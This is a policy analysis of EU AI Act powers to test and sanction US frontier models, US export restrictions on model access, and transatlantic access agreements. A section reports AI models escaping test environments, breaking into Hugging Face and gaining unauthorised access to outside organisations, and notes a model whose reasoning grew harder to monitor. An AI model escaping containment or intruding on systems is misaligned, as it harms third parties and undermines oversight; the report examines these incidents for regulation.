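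The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can extend to the model's parameters, the computers that host it and everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the tests, and the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. ENISA and Anthropic spent part of the summer negotiating over similar questions.

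*Article 93* lets the Commission respond to a bad result by requesting that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Although these measures are worded as requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model without proving that the model is dangerous. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

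None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or take a copy of a model by force. If a company pays fines rather than comply, the Commission's remaining option is to exclude the model from the EU market, which would also cut off its European users.

The Act also gives officials a right to test a model, but not to use it for other work. The AI Office may test whether a model can break into a bank's systems, but it cannot order the developer to provide the model to that bank or to use it to search a ministry's software for flaws. The Act therefore helps European governments learn what US models can do, but does little for those that depend on the models for daily work or defence.

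### What signatories of the Code promised

Most of the Act's duties are general. For example, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce the risks they find. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more specific measures. Developers that sign it, as Anthropic has, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that uses its own methods instead must convince the Commission that they are adequate.

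Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They also promise to give outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

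These promises are useful, but the developer picks the evaluators, and neither the AI Office nor a national agency such as the BSI can insist on being one. Even AISI got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026).

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. That leniency has ended, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

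### A test of a new US model, step by step

Suppose a US developer starts selling a new model in Europe, and the AI Office wants to know whether the model can break into a well-defended network. The table shows the steps, including those that follow if the developer refuses.

| Step | Deadline | How the developer could delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Two weeks after its training reaches the Act's threshold, or after the developer knows it will | Argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
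| AI Office holds a "structured dialogue" with the developer (optional) | None | Prolong the talks |
| Commission requests documents | Set by the Commission | Ask for more time, or answer narrowly |
| AI Office consults the AI Board | None | None |
| Commission appoints experts (optional) | None | Question their independence |
| Commission demands access to the model | Set by the Commission | Ask for more time, go to court, or refuse |
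| Commission sends preliminary findings on a refusal | At least 21 days for the developer to reply | Use the time allowed, or ask for more |
| Commission imposes a fine | Five years from the offence, longer if it keeps investigating | Appeal to the Court of Justice |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold in the first row. A developer gains little by contesting this presumption, because if the Commission rejects its arguments, the duties apply from the day the model reached the threshold.

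The AI Office could also ask for access straight away, without first requesting documents. It could rely on the second ground for a test, because *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must address. Its case would be stronger with a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can also appoint panel members as testers without an open call for candidates.

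For a hacking test, the Commission would probably demand a version of the model without its cyber safeguards and a connection fast enough to run many attempts at once. The developer could object that this goes too far, since the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the test. It would have a good argument against handing over the parameters, because AISI's results show that testers can learn a great deal without them. Its case for keeping the safety filters on would be weaker, since a filter that blocks hacking would prevent testers from measuring how well the model can hack. The developer could challenge the demand in the EU courts, but a lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it.

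If a developer refused outright, a slow procedure would follow. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission has no deadline for its decision. In urgent cases, the Commission can bar the model from the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. A court may strike down this emergency power if it is challenged, because it appears in the implementing regulation, which the Commission wrote itself, and not in Articles 92, 93 or 101 of the Act. A developer could argue that the Act authorised the Commission to write procedures but not to add sanctions.

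Slow cooperation is a more likely problem than refusal. A company that grants access late, or grants less than the Office wanted, is harder to penalise than one that refuses. It may not have to stall for long, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about ten weeks. If the Office spent that time arguing about access, it would end up testing an outdated model.

### Which models the powers reach

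The duties on developers of general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, which means first making it available there commercially, whether or not the developer charges for it. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include a paid interface, a cloud service, a download and a chatbot.

In May, LaCasse reports, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August if it wanted to operate in the EU. That is true of the company, but the Act applies to each model separately. Anthropic sold other models in Europe in April and May, but no EU organisation is known to have had Mythos Preview then, so even if the powers had already been in force, Anthropic could have argued that this model was not on the EU market. That argument became harder to defend in June, when Anthropic invited companies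 from several EU countries to use Mythos. Each European customer that a developer admits to a restricted release strengthens the Commission's claim to a right to inspect the model.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that relied on an unreleased model to run or protect a chatbot it sells in Germany might therefore fall under the Act. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, supports this view by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the same recital excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before it puts them on the market. The Commission's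 guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what counts as research rather than use.

The research exclusion makes it uncertain whether the AI Office can test a model before release. Stan writes that it can, and the duty to notify the Commission early gives the Office a chance to ask for access. But a developer could reply that it is still doing research and has placed nothing on the market. OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI four days of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the AI Office cannot be sure that it could legally require as much.

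Article 2(3) creates a different gap by leaving member states' powers over national security untouched and excluding AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes (as quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a model sold to the public even if an army also uses it, but not a system made only for an army. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security overlap, so some cases will be hard to classify. A tool that protects power stations from foreign hackers, for example, could belong to either.

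The exception also means that the AI Office may test a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, but not to answer a question from the BSI or a defence ministry. National market authorities can ask the Office to request information they need for their own supervision. The implementing regulation has no comparable procedure for passing test results to intelligence services, although results on hacking would be of great interest to them.

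Finally, a developer can stay out of the EU market. For a general-purpose product this would be expensive, because the developer would lose European customers to competitors. A specialised hacking model with a few dozen approved users brings in less money, so withholding it costs less. The Act is therefore weakest for restricted models like Mythos, the ones European governments were most anxious to examine.

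### When US law forbids what EU law demands

If an order like the one of 12 June were in force when the Commission demanded access, the developer could not obey both governments. The implementing regulation contains no rule for this situation.

The company would almost certainly obey Washington, as Anthropic did in June under threat of criminal penalties. The Commission can threaten a fine, after a procedure that gives the company at least three weeks to answer. It could also extend the deadline for access while the company applied for a US licence. That would avoid a confrontation, but the Commerce Department would then determine when the test could take place.

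The Commission could legally fine the developer, because Article 101 covers intentional refusals and a company that obeys a foreign order refuses intentionally. However, the Commission must consider the nature and gravity of the offence, and the developer would argue that it had no choice. Threatening to ban the model from the market would put no pressure on the developer if the US government had already withdrawn it from Europe. A fine would still hurt the developer, because the Commission calculates it on worldwide turnover.

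Examining a model's parameters is the most thorough form of inspection, but also the easiest for Washington to block. The Commission may ask for the parameters, but sending them to Brussels would be much more clearly an export under US law than answering questions through an interface. Washington could forbid it with a private letter to the developer. To reduce this risk, the Commission could appoint American experts to run the tests inside the United States. The June order concerned foreign destinations and foreign persons, so it would not obviously have stopped them, though the US government might still have objected to their sending detailed results to Brussels.

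The Act gives European officials a right against the developer but not against the US government. That is still a considerable improvement on the spring of 2026, when they had no right against either.

### The AI Office's staff and first requests

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have published this number, but Pisonero Hernández similarly reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. AISI, with a much larger technical staff, needed five months to build Zero Energy. The AI Office also has to read developers' documents, prepare legal decisions and defend them in court.

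The Commission was recruiting more staff for the AI Office as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The Scientific Panel's 60 members could also help, but the European Commission notes that most work in academia, so few can spend months on a single test. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must also consider any contracts the expert had with a developer in the previous 12 months. This can limit its choice, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

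The Office began with requests for information, which need fewer people than tests. Euractiv reported that the first went out in late August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

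These were sensible subjects to start with. A developer's answer about outside evaluation should show whether it is keeping its promises under the Code, and an evasive answer would give the Office grounds to run its own test. But the Commission has not published the requests or the replies, so outsiders cannot judge how much the Commission has learned.

### The agent break-ins as a test of jurisdiction

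In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that on 31 July, two days before the new powers began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The Commission was already in talks with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

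OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The practical difference the powers have made so far is that in the autumn officials could reject an inadequate answer and threaten a fine when they asked again. In May, when Anthropic's meetings with the Commission produced nothing to test, they could only ask for another meeting.

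Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked the two companies for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Stanciuc dates these requests to October, so the companies may have received a second set after the August round. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

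Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers who doubt it cite the exemptions for research. One, which activeMind.legal reproduces, covers models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so it hardly fits a commercial product. Article 2(8) is a better defence, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the companies can say they never intended their tests to leave the laboratory.

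The Commission still has a reasonable case. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the Commission's list of such risks includes loss of control. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case against OpenAI may be easier because one of the two models involved was its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe, it could not easily argue that the test came before the market release.

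Another difficulty is that the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied, but the AI Office was still treating signatories of the Code leniently. A court might not accept a large fine for conduct in that period. A misleading reply to a request sent after August would be much easier to punish.

If the Commission wins, developers will have to answer to EU regulators for how they test models in California. The AI Office will have no clear authority over accidents in laboratories if the Commission loses, even though an escaped model can attack a European hospital as easily before its release as afterwards.

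### Developers' definitions and Hungary's proposal

Martino Lena argues that access alone will not make the Office an independent judge. Under the Code, developers largely decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test, what level of risk is acceptable and how much of their reasoning to explain. She cites OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena accepts that this is defensible, but objects that OpenAI presented a choice about which error to risk as if it were a technical detail, and that another developer could choose differently without the Office being able to compare the results.

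OpenAI's choice was the cautious one, since it makes the model look more dangerous. Her second example is more worrying. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it considered it well aligned. No test result could have settled how much monitoring is enough, so the decision depended on the company's judgement.

She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such choices and require them to explain each one. This would need few technical staff and would make companies easier to compare. Article 92 is a more direct remedy because it lets the Office set its own tests and its own standard for passing them. But 36 people cannot repeat every important test for every new model, so the Office will have to rely on developers' reports for most models.

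Martino Lena also mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A resident team could see decisions, such as when to stop testing, as a company made them, instead of reading a justification afterwards. It would also learn of an escaped agent sooner than officials in Brussels did in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to a similar arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside it.

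The Act probably does not provide a legal basis for permanent inspection teams at US developers. The Commission can demand the same access that a developer's employees have, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose and a time limit. Permanent teams would require new legislation or the company's consent. The US government could also stop them, because they would be foreign nationals working with unreleased models on US soil. The inspectors might also come to share the company's views, and the AI Office could hardly spare the staff to rotate them.

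Hungary's minister for science and technology, Zoltán Tanács, said on 1 December that the EU should act as one and seek an international agreement on safe AI development (Ancsy, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He did not mention the resident teams in his reported remarks, but an agreement that included the United States could provide the consent those teams would need.

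## Promises of access between governments

The AI Act cannot stop the US government from ordering developers to cut off Europe, so in June 2026 European leaders began asking Washington to promise to keep access open. They raised the matter at the G7 summit a few days after the order of 12 June, and again when the EU joined a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. By early December, Washington had announced no such promise.

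### The G7's "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US banned foreign users. Around the opening dinner, several delegates talked with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, three diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

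The partners could be countries or companies. An exemption for Germany would have covered every German hospital and ministry, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A list of companies would have been easier to apply, but Washington would have picked the members one by one and might have left out public agencies such as the BSI.

The Europeans appealed mostly to American self-interest. Sources quoted by The National (2026) said a US government worried about China catching up should exchange innovations with trusted partners. German chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with Washington, but added that Europe had to catch up. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that US companies could lose value if they suddenly switched off access, according to an AP report in Newsday (2026). This was probably the best argument of the three, because a customer who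 might lose a model within 90 minutes has reason to pay less for it or keep a second supplier. Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), though Amodei could not lift the ban.

The G7 summit produced no access scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. They also agreed to work towards common ways of evaluating models. Macron expected progress on access within weeks, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

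Lutnick's list of 26 June worked much like a trusted-partner scheme, but only for US organisations. The controls ended four days later, which made the question of allied access less urgent but did not settle it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was still deciding which allies could use Mythos when NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, and that the dispute was discussed only outside the formal sessions.

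### Pax Silica and Roberto Viola's request

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative in which governments coordinate to protect the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and chips to energy, mainly to reduce reliance on China. In April 2026, Sweden and Greece were members but the EU was not. That month, the Brussels think tank CERRE considered a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for the time being. Its *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) suggested that a "club" of democracies might work better later.

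The EU joined about two months later. France had been the main obstacle and had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao (2026). That article, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* and cites Euronews. Reiners writes that France gave way after it received informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy US export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. The controls matter to Europe because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

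Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior official for digital policy, travelled to Washington to sign for the EU. His "number one ask" was a guarantee of future access to advanced US chips and AI models. According to Reiners, he did not get even an informal guarantee. News of the EU's entry came out on 24 June, while the ban on foreign users was still in force.

The promise about ASML is easier to rely on than a promise of access would have been, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. If Washington broke the promise and demanded matching controls, the Dutch could refuse, though they would risk American pressure in other areas. European governments would have no similar power to refuse if Washington broke a promise of access and the model was cut off.

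The EU also gave little in return for membership. Tao reports that the Commission confirmed the Pax Silica declaration is a political statement with no legal force. At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that its signatories commit to pro-growth policies rather than strict regulation. Italy signed it without joining Pax Silica, as Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* notes.

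### What governments have agreed since

In the autumn Washington asked its partners to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security, but EU countries objected to vague definitions, wording about superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). On 15 November the US State Department announced that the United States and nine other countries, including the UK, had signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the protection of supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

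The declaration covers software and technical knowledge as well as ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign within days, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). The same report says the declaration sets out principles and creates no binding export control system. None of its reported terms requires the United States to keep a model available, so signing gave Britain no known protection against another order like the one in June.

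The EU's agreement with Canada is friendlier but cannot supply what Viola asked for. In a joint statement of 30 October, Canada and the European Union (2026) launched an "Alliance for the Future" and promised to work together on cloud services, computing power, data, models and software. They want the cloud and computing infrastructure to be "trusted and sovereign". Neither side controls the leading US models, so neither can promise them to the other. They could pool money for alternatives, or negotiate together with Washington and the developers. Reiners thinks the alliance is partly meant to increase their bargaining power. Canada also has its own reason to look for partners, because Pax Silica leaves it out. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists this omission among the common criticisms of the initiative.

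The Commission is also preparing for the possibility that no guarantee will come. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) reports that the blueprint on access the Commission announced in July is to include contingency measures in case "a provider or a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws a model. According to The Record, the Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which European bodies would buy access collectively. A joint contract could require a developer to announce its own changes in advance, but it could hardly require the developer to disobey an order from its government.

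### The American case against digital sovereignty

In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues that countries weaken themselves by trying to own every part of their AI. He criticizes the United Nations, which he says encourages every country to have its own computers, data and models. He imagines forty governments each financing a national champion. The companies would all copy last year's technology for markets too small to support them, while American companies moved on to the next invention.

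Helberg considers a country sovereign if it can contribute something new, and he calls this "innovation sovereignty". He thinks such a country should use the best technology its trusted partners offer and keep what its own companies learn from using it. Pax Silica is meant to help by combining one partner's computing power with another's minerals, talent or capital.

European estimates of the price of a home-grown frontier model support Helberg's point about cost. His main example is less convincing. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G mobile equipment and bought from trusted allies. But American network operators own the base stations they bought, which stand on their own sites, and they could buy the next ones from more than one allied company. A European ministry that uses Fable 5 owns nothing that would keep working after a suspension.

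Helberg published the essay on 23 June, eleven days into the ban, and mentioned neither the ban nor any guarantee of access. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that American-led systems should become "the global default" and complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Many Europeans worry that their dependence on American-led systems could be used in the same way.

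Reiners shares Helberg's aim of a US-led AI industry that outcompetes China's, but thinks Washington should guarantee allies' access to achieve it. His main reasons are that the US needs European help to break China's hold on critical minerals, and that Europeans who fear being cut off may turn to Chinese open-weight models, which are much cheaper and, in his judgement, perform comparably. He adds that the administration accepted this kind of argument in 2025, when it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China on the grounds that restricting sales would give the market to Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei.

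If that reasoning justifies selling chips to a rival, it justifies guaranteeing allies access to models even more. But a guarantee would take away a tool that the Commerce Department has defended before Congress and is unlikely to give up willingly.

### What an agreement would have to contain

An assured-access agreement would have to settle at least five questions. The table compares terms Europe might ask for with what applied on the evening of 12 June.

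| Question | A term Europe might ask for | What applied on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Which models and users does it cover? | All models above an agreed level of capability, for a list of approved organisations | Washington excluded every foreign user of two models |
| How much notice must Washington give? | 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for allies |
| On what grounds may it suspend access? | Specific evidence of misuse or of a leak involving that user | A general warning about hostile military intelligence services |
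| Who can appeal? | The user's government, to a joint panel with a deadline | Only Anthropic could apply for a licence |
| What happens during a dispute? | Service continues, if necessary with extra monitoring | Service stopped at once |

The first term to settle is which models and users the agreement covers, because the other terms protect only those. The agreement would have to define models by capability, since a list of named models signed in May would have missed Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. A list of approved organisations would also have spared Anthropic from checking the nationality of millions of users. Lutnick's list of 26 June showed that such a list can work. A European list drawn up in advance could have kept hospitals and cyber agencies connected on the first night.

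Thirty days' notice would have prevented the interruption, because Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. Washington would resist such a long delay, because a government that believes hostile spies are using a model will not wait a month to restrict it, and it would insist on an exception for emergencies. With 72 hours' notice in an emergency, European users would still have lost Fable 5, but they would have had time to move their work to an older model.

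The permitted grounds for suspension would need careful wording. If the agreement allowed suspension for "national security" without defining the term, the June order would have complied with it. A requirement for evidence about the particular user would have protected ENISA or a German hospital, since Lutnick accused neither of anything. It would also have ruled out a suspension over a quarrel between a developer and its own government. A flaw in the model itself, such as the weakness Amazon's researchers reported, is harder to address because it concerns every user. In that case, the agreement could let Washington require a repair or extra safeguards before it stopped the service.

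A right of appeal would have done little for users of Fable 5, because even a fast panel would have needed most of the 18 days. It would have been more useful for Mythos 5, which approved US organisations regained on 26 June but ENISA did not have until September. A panel with a deadline could have made Washington consent or explain its refusal. But it could not have settled the terms that ENISA and Anthropic were arguing about, so Europe would need a contract with the developer as well as an agreement with the US government.

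A promise of continued service during a dispute would have helped most, because European users would have kept their access while the two governments argued. It is also the hardest term to enforce, because no company would risk criminal penalties by relying on a diplomatic text. US law would have to state that a company commits no offence by serving approved users until the dispute is over.

### Why the form of the promise matters

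A promise by an administration is the weakest form of guarantee. No court enforces it, and the officials who made it or their successors can drop it. Even a formal regulation can be short-lived, as the Biden administration's rule on model parameters was, and a guarantee of access could disappear the same way.

A statute would bind the commerce secretary directly, and only Congress could repeal it. Congress could amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could not cut off approved allied users without the agreed notice and grounds. It would also have to allow court challenges, because the act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a government agency. With such a law in place, Anthropic could have asked a judge to stop an order that violated it, instead of only saying that it disagreed.

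A treaty falls between the two. It needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate and binds later administrations under international law. But US courts might not apply it unless Congress also passes a law to carry it out, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. If a US order cut off a European hospital's access, a treaty without such a law might initially help the hospital little more than a promise would.

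Neither a statute nor a treaty appears close. The House of Representatives moved in the opposite direction in January with its bill on remote access. A written promise from the administration would still be worth having, because an official who wanted to break it would have to consider the damage to America's reputation and might consult the State Department first.

### What Europe could offer in return

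If Washington will not guarantee access out of self-interest, Europe would have to offer something in exchange. *Europe 2031*, a widely discussed fictional scenario, argues for urgency. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, says that its writers have ties to MIT, Google DeepMind and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and that it appeared on 11 June, the day before the US order. The scenario follows a European civil servant who cannot persuade her superiors to invest in AI. By April 2029 in the story, Europe depends on American AI but the US does not depend on Europe for anything comparable, so retaliation would hurt Europe more than the US.

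In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects two proposed exchanges between Europe and the US. In the first, as she describes it, Europe would give large US cloud companies energy and faster building permits, and they would build data centres in Europe and guarantee access to frontier models. In the second, proposed by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, America would build the models and Europe would contribute its factories and industrial expertise. In Caffarra's hostile summary, supporters of this industrial bargain promise that European data will stay on local machines and that European companies will get a fair share of the profits.

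Caffarra replies that the profits go to whichever side has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. Once a factory has built one model into its processes and runs on that supplier's computers, it has no practical alternative, and the supplier can change the terms. She thinks contracts cannot prevent this, because they are "almost never enforceable" in the long term. She cites the last generation of American platforms as a precedent. European businesses expected fair treatment from search engines and app stores because these needed their content, but they ended up among two million apps with only two stores to deal with.

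Each argument depends on premises that somebody could test.

| Argument | Premise | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| *Europe 2031* | Losing the best models would do grave economic damage | Compare companies that use frontier models with similar ones that use weaker models |
| *Europe 2031* | Europe has energy and sites to offer | Measure spare grid capacity, power prices and waiting times for permits |
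| Leicht | US developers need European industrial expertise and cannot easily get it elsewhere | See what they offer European manufacturers, and what they offer American and Asian ones |
| Leicht | Companies can use a US model without giving their knowledge away | Audit where the data goes in existing installations |
| Caffarra | Deep integration removes the alternatives | Time and price the move of a working factory from one model to another |
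| Caffarra | Contracts fail to protect the weaker side over time | Examine how long-term cloud contracts have ended |

The energy premise looks weakest. Caffarra cites forecasts that Europe will fall far short of the new energy it needs over the next five years. Sevenard and Cook, who want Europe to build much more, also complain of expensive power and slow grid connections. A government that offers scarce electricity to an American cloud company takes it from other users. Permits are a better offer because governments control them and can speed them up at little expense.

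Some users need the very best models more than others. Caffarra says open-weight models have narrowed the gap, and AISI found that they lag by only months on cyber tasks. A machine maker can probably accept that delay, but a cyber defence agency may not be able to.

Caffarra goes too far on contracts, since courts routinely enforce even long ones. Her point about alternatives is stronger, and a buyer can act on it before signing, for example by keeping a second model ready to use. Her platform comparison fits less well for companies with rare knowledge, such as makers of specialised turbines, because most apps had close substitutes. But if every manufacturer negotiates alone, a developer can play one off against another, so Leicht's bargain would be safer for Europe if its companies negotiated together.

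Neither exchange would have stopped the June order, because the companies that would receive the energy or the data do not control US export policy. To protect itself against Washington, Europe would have to offer something that Washington wants. It has ASML's machines, a large market and its support against China, but RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that it "holds only limited leverage in the AI value chain". The Pax Silica talks also suggest that this leverage is limited, but they tested it only mildly, because the EU gave a signature with no legal force and did not make it conditional on access. Withholding something the US badly wanted, such as cooperation on chip-making equipment, would be a harder test, but it could provoke the cut-off that Europe fears.

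Caudron would avoid the bargain. He argues that Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones, and should compete on how well it applies them. He also believes that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. If he is right about usefulness, Europe should give up less for access. But the BSI would still need to examine the most powerful models, because attackers may use them whether or not Europe does.

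*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) tries to turn the demand for guaranteed access into a programme. A group of experts convened by the economist Monika Schnitzer published it in September, with Daniel Privitera of KIRA as editorial lead. Its senior council also includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and, according to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026), the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The strategy is not a consensus document, so the people listed may not agree with every proposal.

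The strategy treats guaranteed access to frontier models as crucial and considers getting it from foreign developers or by building the models in Europe. It concentrates on foreign models because a European project would be too expensive. Nič reports the strategy's estimate of roughly €800 billion over the first three years, or about €267 billion a year, which is more than the EU's annual budget. Even at half that cost, the strategy would have good reason to pursue foreign access first.

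It also calls for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one…* That is very ambitious, since Epoch AI estimates that all countries outside the United States and China have only about 10% between them now. More computing power would improve Europe's position because American developers short of capacity would have a reason to run their models in Europe, and European developers could use the same machines if talks failed. Both advantages depend on who controls the data centres. If American cloud companies own them, Washington could also order those companies to stop serving European users.

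## Recognising each other's evaluations

A government that only wants to know what a model can do may not need access to it, because it could rely on another government's tests. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. For example, AISI might test how well a new OpenAI model breaks into networks, and Estonia would treat the result as if an Estonian agency had produced it. Estonia would not need a laboratory or a separate agreement with OpenAI, but recognition would not protect its own access to the model.

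In *Safer together*, an article published shortly before the AI institutes' first joint meeting in November 2024, the think tank The Future Society proposed that the institutes recognise each other's evaluations. It expected a model that had passed tests in one country to gain credibility in the others, which would save public money and spare developers repeated procedures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers do not want to arrange access differently for every institute, or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

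### Sharing, testing together and being bound

Governments can share results without recognising them. AISI published its findings on Zero Energy, so an Estonian official can cite them in a warning without any agreement. Officials who want unpublished material, such as the full record of an attack, need AISI's consent and probably the developer's.

In a joint test, several institutes agree on tasks and settings, divide the work and compare results. They learn each other's methods and can catch each other's mistakes, but each government still draws its own conclusion.

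Recognition in the strict sense limits what a government may do. Suppose Estonian law required a security test before a ministry could buy a model, and Estonia had agreed to recognise AISI's tests. The Estonian authority would then have to accept a pass from AISI and could not demand another test. Such an agreement has little purpose unless a test has legal consequences. Because testing is voluntary in Britain and the US, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, write reports rather than issue passes, so other states have few formal decisions to recognise.

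### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. France is the only EU country with its own seat, and the Commission's AI Office represents the EU as a whole. Germany has since set up an institute, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but in July 2026 the network still had its ten original members.

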